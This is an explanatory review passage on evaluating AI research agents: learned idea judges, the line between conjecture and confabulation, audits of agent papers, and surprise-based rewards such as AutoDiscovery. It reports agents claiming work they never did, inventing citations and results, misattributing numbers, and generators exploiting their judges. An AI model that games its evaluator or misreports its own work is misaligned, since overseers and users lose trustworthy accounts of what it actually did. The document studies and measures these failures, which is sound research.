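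Experts in artificial intelligence compared the trained model with the original on 30 open research questions from doctoral students. They gave the trained model 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, against 2.83 for the original, and 3.38 against 2.93 for expected effectiveness. Feasibility was slightly lower, at 3.13 against 3.29. These ratings suggest that the training did more than teach the model to fool the judge. However, the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel, and nobody tested any of the ideas.

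Rewarding ideas for matching real papers reduces the reward for nonsense, but it also trains a model to reproduce what other researchers did. An idea that is better than the published one gets no reward unless the two are similar. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour familiar kinds of work over more radical ideas.

### Learning from reviewers and citations

Another option is to train the judge instead of relying on a general-purpose model. Xin and colleagues trained two small models on 19,670 pairs of ideas to give the better idea in each pair a higher score. The difference between two scores corresponds to a probability:

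probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A lead of 1 point therefore means a probability of about 73 per cent. In some training pairs, the better idea came from a paper with better reviews, and in others from a paper with more citations. The rest were artificial, such as an idea paired with a deliberately weakened one.

The test used pairs of newer papers. In the review pairs, one paper had been accepted and the other rejected, and their average reviewer scores differed by at least 0.5. In the citation pairs, one paper had gathered citations at least twice as fast as the other.

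| Test | Best of 23 existing evaluators | Best IdeaReward model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper did reviewers prefer? | 62.8% | 67.8% | 50% |
| Which paper gathered citations faster? | 60.6% | 72.4% | 50% |

This is an improvement, but the scores are still noisy. The imaginary judge in the selection example, whose scores are half quality and half error, would pick the better of two random ideas 75 per cent of the time. IdeaReward did worse, even though the test excluded close calls. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because reviewers read the finished papers, including the results, while the model was given only the ideas.

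Reviewers also favour different qualities from those that attract citations. SciJudge, an earlier model trained on citations, was the best existing evaluator on the citation pairs but scored only 51.6 per cent on the review pairs.

Xin and colleagues also had IdeaReward and other evaluators each choose the best of seven generated ideas on each of 60 topics. Excluding ties, two experts preferred IdeaReward's choice to GPT-5.5's 63.3 per cent of the time, but this preference was not statistically significant. They favoured IdeaReward more clearly over a general-purpose reward model, preferring its choice 81.6 per cent of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the comparison shows only that IdeaReward's choices appealed to experts.

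False findings can be published and widely cited, so a model that predicted reviews and citations perfectly could still favour false claims. Xin and colleagues also did not train an idea generator on IdeaReward's scores, so it is unclear how long IdeaReward would stay accurate once a generator began to exploit its mistakes. As a safeguard, Yang and Shi recommend reporting precision on a set of checkable claims alongside any such score.

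## What separates a wrong conjecture from a confabulation?

Most of the claims from Yang and Shi's evolved set-up were false, but a program could check each one against a table of results. The daylight answer differs because the assistant also invented the runs that support it.

### Drawing the line

A conjecture may be false, but the assistant offers it as untested and says what result would refute it. A confabulation misstates what the assistant read, did or found. An evaluator can detect a confabulation without a new experiment by comparing the assistant's statement with the record of its work, such as the files it opened, the code it ran and the results it saved.

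Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use a similar test for overclaiming in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. An agent overclaims when, in its final response, it claims an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts, such as having read a file it never opened. The test does not depend on the agent's intentions or on whether its work is correct. Confabulation is slightly broader because it also covers invented papers and results that appear nowhere in the record.

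The table applies the line to the tube explanation, which is true in every row.

| What the assistant writes | What it did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Perhaps the tubes leach a compound that blocks the enzyme. If so, samples in glass should keep more activity. | It tested nothing. | Conjecture |
| Samples in glass kept more activity. | It compared glass with plastic. | Reported result |
| Samples in glass kept more activity. | It tested nothing. | Confabulation |
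| A 2019 paper reports that these tubes leach the compound. | It found no such paper, because none exists. | Confabulation |

The same sentence about glass appears twice with different verdicts, so a judge who has only the text cannot tell an honest report from an invented one.

Some claims are neither wrong conjectures nor confabulations. If the assistant proposes a mould that no filter can stop and no culture can reveal, it has misreported nothing, but it hasn't said what would refute the idea. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, audited 800 research runs by eight AI systems and found that in 44.6 per cent of them the agent had set a condition for disproof that was impossible to meet. An evaluator can return such a claim and ask for a better test.

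The word "hallucination" can refer to both confabulations and conjectures. *Multimodal Large Language Models Can Significantly Advance Scientific Reasoning* (2025) calls a fabricated citation a "factual hallucination" and a plausible but unvalidated hypothesis an "exploratory hallucination", which can be useful if clearly identified as speculative. A hypothesis that is labeled this way and comes with a way to refute it is a conjecture.

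### An invented citation for a true idea

The 2019 paper in the table does not exist, but the tubes do leach the compound. The citation is a confabulation and the idea is still worth testing, so each statement needs its own verdict. The laboratory should delete the citation and return to the biochemist's prior of 2 per cent. Otherwise, the biochemist might consider the matter settled and skip the glass test.

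Some systems often invent references. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) checked 75 papers by five systems and found that up to 21 per cent of a system's references were invented. Fei and colleagues found invented sources in 13 of 100 runs by one system and 61 of 100 by another. In 19 per cent of all runs, an agent cited a source that did not support the sentence. Such a citation also misstates what the agent read, and it is harder to catch than an invented source because the source may well exist.

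### A right answer with a wrong explanation

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave coding agents a simulated light detector embedded in ice and asked them to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent reached a result that held up under the conditions it cited, but defended it with a faulty explanation. The explanation either contradicted the agent's own data or extended to conditions the agent had not tested.

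Three of these agents measured the share of photons that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event's own duration. At a distance of 10 metres, electrons averaged 0.92 and muons 0.69, so the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper first burst of light. With the fixed one-nanosecond window, the order reverses for the same events, with muons at 0.37 and electrons at 0.17. Electron events contain far more photons, and a few late ones stretch the event until most of its light falls in the first quarter. At 25 metres, both particles averaged 0.51 on the agents' measure, so it could not separate them.

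These explanations seem closer to wrong conjectures stated with too much confidence than to confabulations. The agents reported their figures correctly, and none of them had calculated the one-nanosecond share that would have exposed the mistake.

Another agent did confabulate. Eulig had given it a false hint that electrons would have the larger share of early photons, which it rejected after checking the data. It then chose a different measure and defended it with three claims that its own tables contradicted. For example, it described a spread in arrival times of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own figure was 6.73. So an agent can honestly correct one error and still misreport its findings a few steps later.

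Eulig proposes testing such an explanation just outside the conditions the agent used. For the enzyme, if an assistant found that shaded samples kept more activity and attributed this to darkness, the laboratory could repeat the comparison with both groups at the same temperature. Testing outside the original conditions exposed the explanations that the agents had applied too broadly, and recalculating the results with the correct measure exposed the rest. But recalculating requires already knowing the correct measure, which is unlikely in new research.

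### A guess that proves right

Suppose the assistant states as fact that the tubes leach a blocking compound, although it has neither tested this nor read about it. The statement is a confabulation even if the laboratory later confirms it, because the assistant presented a guess as knowledge.

If the assistant states 100 such guesses as facts and 20 prove right, it misleads the laboratory 80 times. An evaluator who rewards the 20 correct statements encourages the habit that also produced the other 80. The laboratory can still use the correct idea, and the assistant could have made it a conjecture by adding "perhaps" and suggesting the glass test.

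### What audits of research agents have found

Early audits found that agents often misreported their experiments. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of cases. Their benchmark has 201 machine learning tasks, but they evaluated the coding agent's experiments on only ten, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The figure also combines invented results with real but invalid experiments. Agents tended to produce fabricated or unverified results after their code failed to run.

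An agent built on an even older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, claimed success on all eight tasks in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025), but none passed verification. To pass, a task needed a finished run in an experiment-logging system, with all the required files and, for some tasks, scores in a set range. This agent did not have to log its runs, so the missing evidence does not prove that it did no work.

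When the system checked for this evidence after each run, two of the eight tasks failed. When it also checked beforehand that the plan specified what evidence to produce, it verified seven tasks and blocked the eighth, which had a faulty plan. These checks can show that a run finished and left the right files, but not that its results support a scientific conclusion.

The best current agents are more reliable, though most still fail strict checks. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote follow-up papers on 15 open problems, nearly all proposed by scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents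 never passed.

That is a failure rate of 84 per cent, which can't be compared with the 80 per cent in MLR-Bench because a paper failed if it broke even one condition. Some of the faults were small. One agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 passes through the data when its logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions after running nine.

GPT-6 Astra was the judge in this audit and also got the best result. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the pass rate evidently depends on the judge. The ranking of the developers may not, since Claude also found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest.

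### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked the 211 numbers that reported results in 18 of the papers, and traced 158 to the right source in the agent's files. Of the other 53, 47 came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and 6 were missing from the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers are misattributed rather than missing.

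In one paper, the agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that score belonged to the method the proposed one was meant to beat. In another, it reported that its method needed 1.57 times as much computation, but in its files 1.57 was a running time in seconds. In the enzyme example, the assistant might test glass tubes, find a gain of 40 per cent, and then report this as the effect of shade.

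A misattributed number is still a confabulation, because it misstates what the agent found. But it is more likely to come from careless reporting than from deliberate invention, and it needs a different check from an invented number. Searching the agent's files for each reported number missed 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported ones, because most of them appeared somewhere in the files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were traceable. But it approved only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were traceable too. A number it does not approve therefore needs a person to look at it and is not evidence of misconduct. Even the six missing numbers may have come from calculations that the agent never saved.

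### Will better models solve this?

Fei and colleagues audited eight systems and found that invented results were much rarer in the strongest ones, with 3 cases in 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. But claims that did not match the work were about equally common in all eight. In 72.1 per cent of runs, the agent's code differed from the method it described. In 82.5 per cent, the agent identified a serious problem in its work and then reported its conclusion unchanged.

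Newer results suggest that Fei and colleagues were too pessimistic when they concluded that stronger models were unlikely to remove unsupported claims. They had reasoned that even current agents can compare a report with their own files but do not do so. In the papers that Lee and colleagues collected, the description matched the code in every check for GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate was 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and between 56 and 84 per cent for the other six agents.

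Agents also misreport simpler work. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent looked at none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. It claimed to have read everything in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. Only the false claims are strictly confabulations, but the omissions can also mislead a user. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

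Outsiders often cannot carry out audits like these. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that developers had released the code for 83 per cent of 24 research systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent.

### Does suppressing confabulation suppress new ideas?

Every hypothesis goes beyond the evidence, so a model that never says anything unsupported might stop proposing hypotheses. Some researchers therefore see hallucinations as a resource. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model could filter hallucinated hypotheses and rank them for testing, but describes this idea as unexplored. *Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) offers a formal definition of useful hallucinations.

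Some evidence suggests that false statements can help a model. *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) found that descriptions of molecules that contained errors improved models' predictions in drug discovery. For one model, the researchers collected 18,872 cases in which a hallucination led to a better prediction than every baseline. In 85 per cent of them, the description got the molecule's structure wrong in a chemically plausible way. Because the sample includes only successes, the 85 per cent does not show how often a false description helps. The descriptions were also used to aid prediction, not as reports that a scientist would rely on.

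Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for a link between creativity and hallucination inside two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They disabled one small component at a time by replacing its output with its average output, and measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They then disabled each of the ten components that mattered most for creativity while the model answered factual questions.

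Disabling several of these components improved the answers more than disabling random components did. Glazer and colleagues report only the components that produced such gains, so the result does not apply to all ten. In a second experiment, they calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity when it wrote creative stories and when it wrote plain ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity made its stories more surprising and its trivia answers less accurate, and subtracting it had the opposite effects.

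They conclude that the trade-off is part of how these models work. But they measured creativity partly by how far each sentence of a story departs in meaning from the one before, and the creative prompts told the models to avoid the obvious storyline. The right answer to a trivia question is often the obvious one, so a model pushed away from obvious answers could do worse at trivia without becoming more likely to invent an experiment.

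Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* that the effect of reducing hallucination on a model's creativity depended on the method, although they had expected creativity to fall. They tested three methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and measured divergent creativity, which means producing varied and unusual answers. For programming problems, they measured the share of techniques in a model's solution that did not appear in a set of human solutions. For stories, they measured the variety of word sequences.

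| Method | How it works | Change in programming | Change in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes and answers questions about it, then revises it | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | The program subtracts the predictions of an early layer of the model from those of a later one | −2.5% to +3% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | The program adds relevant documents to the prompt | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

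The ranges cover different models. Chain of Verification raised divergent creativity in most of them, DoLa usually lowered it slightly, and retrieval made little consistent difference. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to consider alternatives. The effects are mostly small. The programming score did not require the solution to work, so a broken program with unusual techniques could score well, but the methods had little effect on a separate measure that required correct solutions. Banerjee and colleagues also raised divergent creativity by strengthening certain layers and weakening others, again without reducing correctness.

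One study used stories and trivia and the other used stories and code, so neither shows what happens to scientific hypotheses. Glazer and colleagues call scientific ideation an open question. The studies also did not measure whether a model misreports its own work. An assistant can freely suggest mould, pollen and dust mites while truthfully stating that it has tested none of them. If there is a trade-off in science, it is more likely to affect methods that make a model more cautious about everything it writes than checks that compare its reports with its logs.

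Recent results suggest that a model can be both original and accurate in its reporting. GPT-6 Astra had the best integrity record in the audit by Lee and colleagues, and it was also one of the two models that proposed most of the non-obvious experiments in Kanke's study. This evidence is not conclusive, since it comes from one model on two different sets of tasks.

### Separating speculation from criticism

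In another approach, one model speculates freely and another criticises its ideas. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) implements this with a Mistral model that proposes hypotheses at a high randomness setting and a Gemini model that searches the web for reasons they might fail. A third model condenses the criticism and sends it back to the first. After eight rounds, an evaluator extracts the surviving hypotheses and rates their feasibility.

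Rodríguez Álvarez compared the full system with a direct request to a model, a model that revised its own ideas, and three versions of the system, each with one part removed. The 180 runs covered only two problems, removing salt from seawater and resolving a parliamentary deadlock. The direct request was among the weakest on most measures. But the model that revised its own ideas had the highest rate of hypotheses that were specific, feasible and novel, with far fewer steps than the full system.

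The full system seemed most useful when ideas had to respect strict physical, legal or institutional limits. Without web search, it went back to making spectacular proposals with little grounding. These results are only a rough guide, because a language model rated feasibility, the novelty score came from comparing the words in the hypotheses, and nobody tested any of the ideas. Rodríguez Álvarez suggests that speculation becomes valuable only when something else checks it.

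## Can surprise be rewarded only when it is borne out?

Developers can design the reward to count surprise only after a test. One system, AutoDiscovery, rewards results that change a language model's answer about a hypothesis. Yang and Shi's score rewards claims for being true more often than other models predicted.

### How AutoDiscovery works

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a dataset for surprises without a research question from the user. The system handles each hypothesis as follows.

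1. A language model plans an analysis of the data and states a hypothesis that predicts the result.
2. The system asks a model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the "true" answers, *b*.
3. Other agents write the code, run it and review the result.
4. The system shows the model the result, asks *n* more times, and counts the "true" answers again, *a*.
5. The hypothesis earns a reward if the average belief has crossed 50 per cent.

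The average beliefs are

before = (1 + b) / (2 + n)

after = (1 + b + a) / (2 + 2n)

The extra 1 and 2 set the starting belief at one half, which represents complete uncertainty. The second formula keeps the earlier answers, so new evidence has to outweigh the old belief.

Suppose the enzyme laboratory has records of samples stored in glass and in plastic, and the hypothesis is that glass preserves more activity. The model answers "true" 2 times out of 10 before the analysis and 10 times out of 10 after it. Its average belief rises from 3/12 = 0.25 to 13/22 = 0.59, so the hypothesis earns a reward. If the model had answered "true" 8 times before the analysis, its belief would have risen from 0.75 to 0.86 and the hypothesis would have earned nothing, because the belief was already high. The hypothesis would also have earned nothing if the model had answered "true" 2 times before the analysis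 and only 7 times after it, because its belief would have reached only 0.45.

These averages come from Beta distributions, which are curves showing how likely each possible degree of belief is. In the first example, the curve changes from Beta(3, 9) to Beta(13, 9). Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two curves:

surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

where θ runs from 0 to 1. Here it comes to about 3.2. The original search ignored the size of this distance and gave every crossing a reward of 1.

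The formula combines the model's answers from before and after it sees evidence, because the model does not reliably take its earlier answers into account. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and its average belief was 0.96. They then showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against. Its new answers averaged 0.51 and seemed to ignore its earlier belief. Combining them with the earlier answers gave 0.74.

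AutoDiscovery counts a surprise when the data lead the model to reject a hypothesis it believed or to accept one it doubted. It therefore rewards informative tests, including those that show a plausible claim to be false. In the tests, rejections of believed hypotheses were the more common kind of surprise.

### Choosing what to test next

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on the results above it. To decide which branch to extend, it calculates

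score = surprises / visits + C × √(2 × ln(parent's visits) / visits)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the system has rarely tried. C sets the balance between them. If C is 1 and the parent has 30 visits, a branch with 6 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.30 + 0.58 = 0.88. A branch with 1 surprise in 5 visits scores 0.20 + 1.17 = 1.37, so the system tries the second branch next.

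Agarwal and colleagues tested this search method on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. The method found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods, and did best on 17 of the datasets. With a newer model, o4-mini, it did no better than a simpler search that always extended the most successful branch. The gain is in the number of results that surprised the model, so it doesn't show that the findings were important.

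A later version lets the model choose among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true". With only two answers, a model with only mild confidence in a claim may answer "true" almost every time and appear certain. The later version also makes the reward grow with the change in average belief, so a result that falls just short of the threshold still earns some reward.

*Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) announced a public version of the system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped develop it. One of its examples is that mutations in two breast cancer genes, PIK3CA and TP53, occur together less often than chance would predict. The model's average belief in this rose from 0.50 to 0.82. By the end of May 2026, researchers had used the service to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses.

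### Do the same results surprise people?

Agarwal and colleagues also ran the search with three other rewards, based only on a model's judgment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with master's degrees or doctorates then assessed 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
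|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two thirds of the findings that changed the model's belief also surprised people, a far larger share than with any other reward. Interest ratings hardly differed between the four searches, so someone who judged by interest alone would have missed this difference.

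Agarwal and colleagues call these people domain experts, but recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform. Participants needed a degree in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science, though not necessarily in the subject of the dataset, and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Among those most familiar with the data, the figure was 0.62. This is good evidence that the model's surprises also surprise people, but weaker evidence that they would surprise a specialist.

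### Surprise from a faulty analysis

A mistake in the code can change a model's belief as easily as a real discovery can. Two annotators checked 175 of AutoDiscovery's analyses from one dataset and judged about 98 per cent of the experiments valid and 98 per cent of the code faithful to the plan, but errors may be more common among the surprising results.

Suppose 10 of 500 analyses are faulty, and half of the faulty ones produce a surprise but only a tenth of the sound ones do. That gives 5 false surprises and 49 genuine ones, so faulty analyses make up 2 per cent of the total but about 9 per cent of the surprises. A search that extends surprising branches would also put more of its effort into following up the errors.

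Sound code can also produce misleading results. A chance pattern in the data can look like evidence, and a search through 500 hypotheses is likely to find some, although random noise does not continually earn reward here as it does in the noisy-television problem. A real pattern can also have a different cause from the one hypothesized, as when shaded samples keep more activity because they are cooler.

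Running the code on a real dataset makes it harder to earn a reward for invented evidence. But Agarwal and colleagues found that models sometimes introduced variables that were not in the data, and that instructions did not fully prevent this. If an assistant could invent its own results, the twelve imaginary runs in the daylight answer could raise the model's belief from 0.25 to 0.59, just as real ones would.

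### Surprise at something already known

The original AutoDiscovery does not show the model relevant earlier findings before asking for its first belief. Once the laboratory has found that glass preserves the enzyme better than plastic, it should not be surprising that glass bottles work better than plastic ones. But the model may be surprised again, and the system then earns a second reward for much the same discovery.

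Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief about each hypothesis. The extra information removed 53.5 per cent of the surprises but created new ones equal to 16 per cent of the original number, a net fall of about 37.5 per cent. Experts thought that earlier findings already pointed towards 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

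Calculating the reward from the updated beliefs made almost no difference to how many genuinely new surprises the search found. The system still chose at random among the hypotheses on each branch. The researchers then made it remove duplicates, skip hypotheses that earlier findings had made much more or less likely, and prefer those least like its previous work. Together, these changes produced about 31 per cent more surprises under the updated beliefs. They could also make the system skip an old question that deserves a better test.

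### A surprising result in breast cancer

The best-tested surprise from AutoDiscovery concerns invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran the system on data from 1,097 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. In a first run of 100 hypotheses, 27 became more probable after the analysis, but the researchers judged none of those 27 clinically useful.

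A breast cancer specialist then spent about four hours writing short comments on the findings, and the system used these in a second run of 500 hypotheses. One of the largest increases in belief was for the hypothesis that two immune-related genes are more active in lobular tumours than in ductal tumours, the most common type. Doctors had generally thought that lobular tumours provoke little immune response, and some immunotherapy trials had excluded patients with them.

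The researchers looked for the same difference in a second group of patients, with 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours. Both genes were more active in the lobular tumours, with medians of 5.54 against 5.48 for one and 5.51 against 5.45 for the other. These differences were small but statistically significant. In the laboratory, they also found more of certain immune cells around 12 lobular tumours than in six samples of normal breast tissue. This supports an immune response in lobular cancer, but they did not examine ductal tumours this way, so the test doesn't show whether the response is stronger than in ductal cancer.

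In its September newsletter, Ai2 (2026) described the finding as an unexpected signal that follow-up research confirmed. But in 2018, *Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* reported higher immune activity in one subtype of lobular cancer, using the same public collection and checking the result in the same second group of patients. AutoDiscovery extended the finding to more subtypes, and the tissue samples were new evidence, but part of what surprised the model was already in the literature.

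Majumder and colleagues did not have the resources to check every surprising hypothesis, and they expect some to be wrong. GeekWire reports that the researchers do not regard their results as proof that immunotherapy would work.

### Paying for truth beyond a forecast

Yang and Shi measure surprise against other models' forecasts and give credit only for true claims. For each claim, the score is 1 if it is true or 0 if it is false, minus the probability that a panel of models gave it:

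excess truth = sum of (truth − panel's probability)

A true claim that the panel rated at 0.3 scores 0.7, and a false one scores −0.3. If the panel is right that such claims are true 30 per cent of the time, the average score is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. An assistant whose claims at that rating are true half the time averages 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per claim. As in Schmidhuber's 1997 betting scheme, a system gains only when it has information its opponent lacks.

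The following invented sets each contain ten claims.

| Set of ten claims | Panel's probability for each | Number true | Excess truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, as forecast | 0.9 | 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Bold, as forecast | 0.1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Safe, better than forecast | 0.8 | 9 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| Bold, better than forecast | 0.1 | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

Bold guesses therefore earn nothing on average unless they come true more often than the panel forecast. However, the last row scores more than the third, although seven of its ten claims are false. The score also leaves out what researchers learn from a failed test. If the panel gave the mould answer a probability of 0.1, that answer would lose 0.1 whether or not testing it led the laboratory to the tubes.

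The panel consists of models other than the one that wrote the claims. Yang and Shi had these models rate every possible claim, then adjusted the ratings to match how often such claims were true. They also adjusted for the type of claim, so that an assistant could not gain much just by choosing the types most often true. They could do this because they had the answer to every claim in their tables. A laboratory would have to adjust its panel's ratings using past claims, which may differ from the new ones.

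### Drafting thirty claims and keeping ten

An optimiser searching for surprising true claims produced Yang and Shi's method of drafting 30 claims and keeping ten. In a separate call, Claude Sonnet was instructed to keep claims that it rated at least 55 per cent likely but predicted other models would rate below 50 per cent.

This set-up had stood out among 19 evaluations, so some of its apparent advantage could have been luck. Yang and Shi therefore tested it in 24 new runs. They also tried keeping the claims that Sonnet rated most likely, and calculated what a random choice from the original drafts would have scored.

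| Method | Precision | Excess truth per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for ten claims | 79% | 1.10 |
| Draft 30 and keep ten at random | 75% | 1.32 |
| Draft 30 and keep the ten most likely | 82% | 0.91 |
| Draft 30 and keep claims others should doubt | 83% | 2.87 |

The final method scored 1.77 higher than simply asking for ten claims, and its precision was slightly higher. Most of the improvement came from how the claims were chosen, since drafting more claims and picking at random added little. Keeping the most likely claims gave almost the same precision but a much lower score, because the panel expected those claims too. The final method used a little over three times as much text as simply asking for ten claims.

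The instructions worked, but perhaps not for the stated reason, and it is not clear how Sonnet chose which claims to keep. When Yang and Shi separately asked it for probabilities, it gave 55 per cent or more to only 27 per cent of the claims it had kept, compared with 45 per cent of those it had dropped.

About 1.04 of the 1.77-point gain came from true claims, and the rest came from avoiding false ones, mainly near misses. The largest single contribution came from avoiding one near miss. The panel had given that claim a probability of 0.97, so each run that included it lost almost a full point.

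The result also depends on a small number of claims. The 240 claims Sonnet kept included only 93 different ones. Removing the ten that contributed most reduces the gain over the original runs from 1.77 to 0.07. Allowing for the repeated claims widens the 90 per cent interval for the gain from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. The gain remains above zero with the main panel's ratings, but is no longer clearly above zero with Sonnet's own.

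Yang and Shi applied the same rule to claims that GPT-6 Astra had already written. The rule did better than choosing the most likely claims on the first benchmark, but not on the second.

### When the score and precision disagree

Excess truth can rise even as precision collapses, as it did in two of the judge-optimised cases. For GPT-6 Astra on the first benchmark, it rose by 1.04 although only 26 per cent of the claims were true. Most of this rise came from replacing false claims with other false claims that the panel rated lower. Replacing a false claim rated at 0.9 with one rated at 0.1, for example, raises excess truth by 0.8 points without adding any true claims.

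The choice of panel can reverse the result. The score rose by 1.04 points when measured against three Claude models but fell by 0.86 when measured against only the two weaker ones. With a weak panel, a strong model can also get credit for facts that other strong models know, so Yang and Shi recommend a panel at least as well informed as the model it scores.

They also do not count a higher score as an improvement if precision falls below 80 per cent of the comparison's. For GPT-6 Astra, the minimum would be about 55 per cent. The judge-optimised set-up falls well below this, while the method of drafting 30 claims meets it.

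### How an earlier measure produced a false gain

Yang and Shi's first measure counted true claims that the panel rated less than 50 per cent likely. Each claim said that one condition made the effect of a change higher or lower. They asked the panel only for the probability of "higher" and subtracted it from 100 to get the probability of "lower". But the condition could also have made no meaningful difference.

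Suppose a panel thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that shade makes the enzyme keep more activity, a 10 per cent chance that the enzyme keeps less, and a 70 per cent chance that shade makes no difference. The subtraction gives "less activity" a probability of 80 per cent instead of 10. If the enzyme did keep less activity, the panel would be very surprised, but the measure would treat the result as expected.

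More than half of the true claims in both benchmarks were "lower" claims, and the measure counted none of them as surprising. This affected the scores when Yang and Shi let models read the results of about 100 small experiments before writing their claims. Claude Opus's score on the first benchmark rose from 1.08 to 2.12 surprising true claims per run, but "higher" claims also rose from 27 to 53 per cent of its output. That shift explained 1.02 of the 1.04-point gain.

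Yang and Shi had settled on the measure before collecting any data, and the false gain passed three rounds of confirmation before an outside audit pointed to the problem. They then asked the panel for the probabilities of all three outcomes. With the corrected count, the experiments lowered Opus's score by 0.75 instead of raising it.

The experiments helped GPT-6 Astra. Its excess truth was about 1.4 points higher on both benchmarks with real results than when Yang and Shi shuffled the same results, so it was using the information in them. However, the experiments were not clearly worth running. On the first benchmark, precision was 50 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a simple request. On the second, asking for 40 claims without any experiments did about as well and used a third less text.

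## How can an evaluation credit wrong but productive ideas?

Yang and Shi's score gives no credit for what a laboratory learns by testing a false idea. To give such credit, an evaluation has to reward something besides truth without rewarding invented evidence. A workable scheme has four parts. Researchers have tested versions of each part, but the combination is only a proposal.

| Part | How it works | What researchers have tested |
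|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An invented fact, citation or result forfeits all credit for the idea. | Audits that detect errors and inventions. The penalty itself is a proposal. |
| Forecast | The assistant gives each conjecture a probability, and a scoring rule grades it later. | Training on biological hypotheses |
| Test | An experiment earns credit if it separates rival explanations. | Choosing experiments in simulations and from published data |
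| Later results | An idea earns more if it works or leads to something that does. | Automatic experiments in machine learning, and coding agents that rewrite themselves |

### Checking what the assistant reports

The evaluator first checks every factual claim, citation and reported result against its source or the assistant's logs. If the assistant invented any of them, it gets no credit for the idea, although the laboratory can still test the idea.

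AI auditors can do much of this work. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor the full record of a research agent's work, including its code and intermediate results. They inserted errors into the agent's claims, and the auditor identified these errors with an F1 of 96.5 out of 100. Among people who had an auditor, the share of reported problems that matched an inserted error was nine times as high as among people who had only the paper and the code. However, inserted errors may be easier to find than an agent's own. An audit like this also needs a complete record that the agent cannot alter.

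Existing safeguards against made-up citations are weak. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8 per cent of non-existent citations get past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv, who do not check reference lists systematically. Once published, these citations spread into the databases that people use to check other citations, so an evaluator should open the source instead of just searching for its title.

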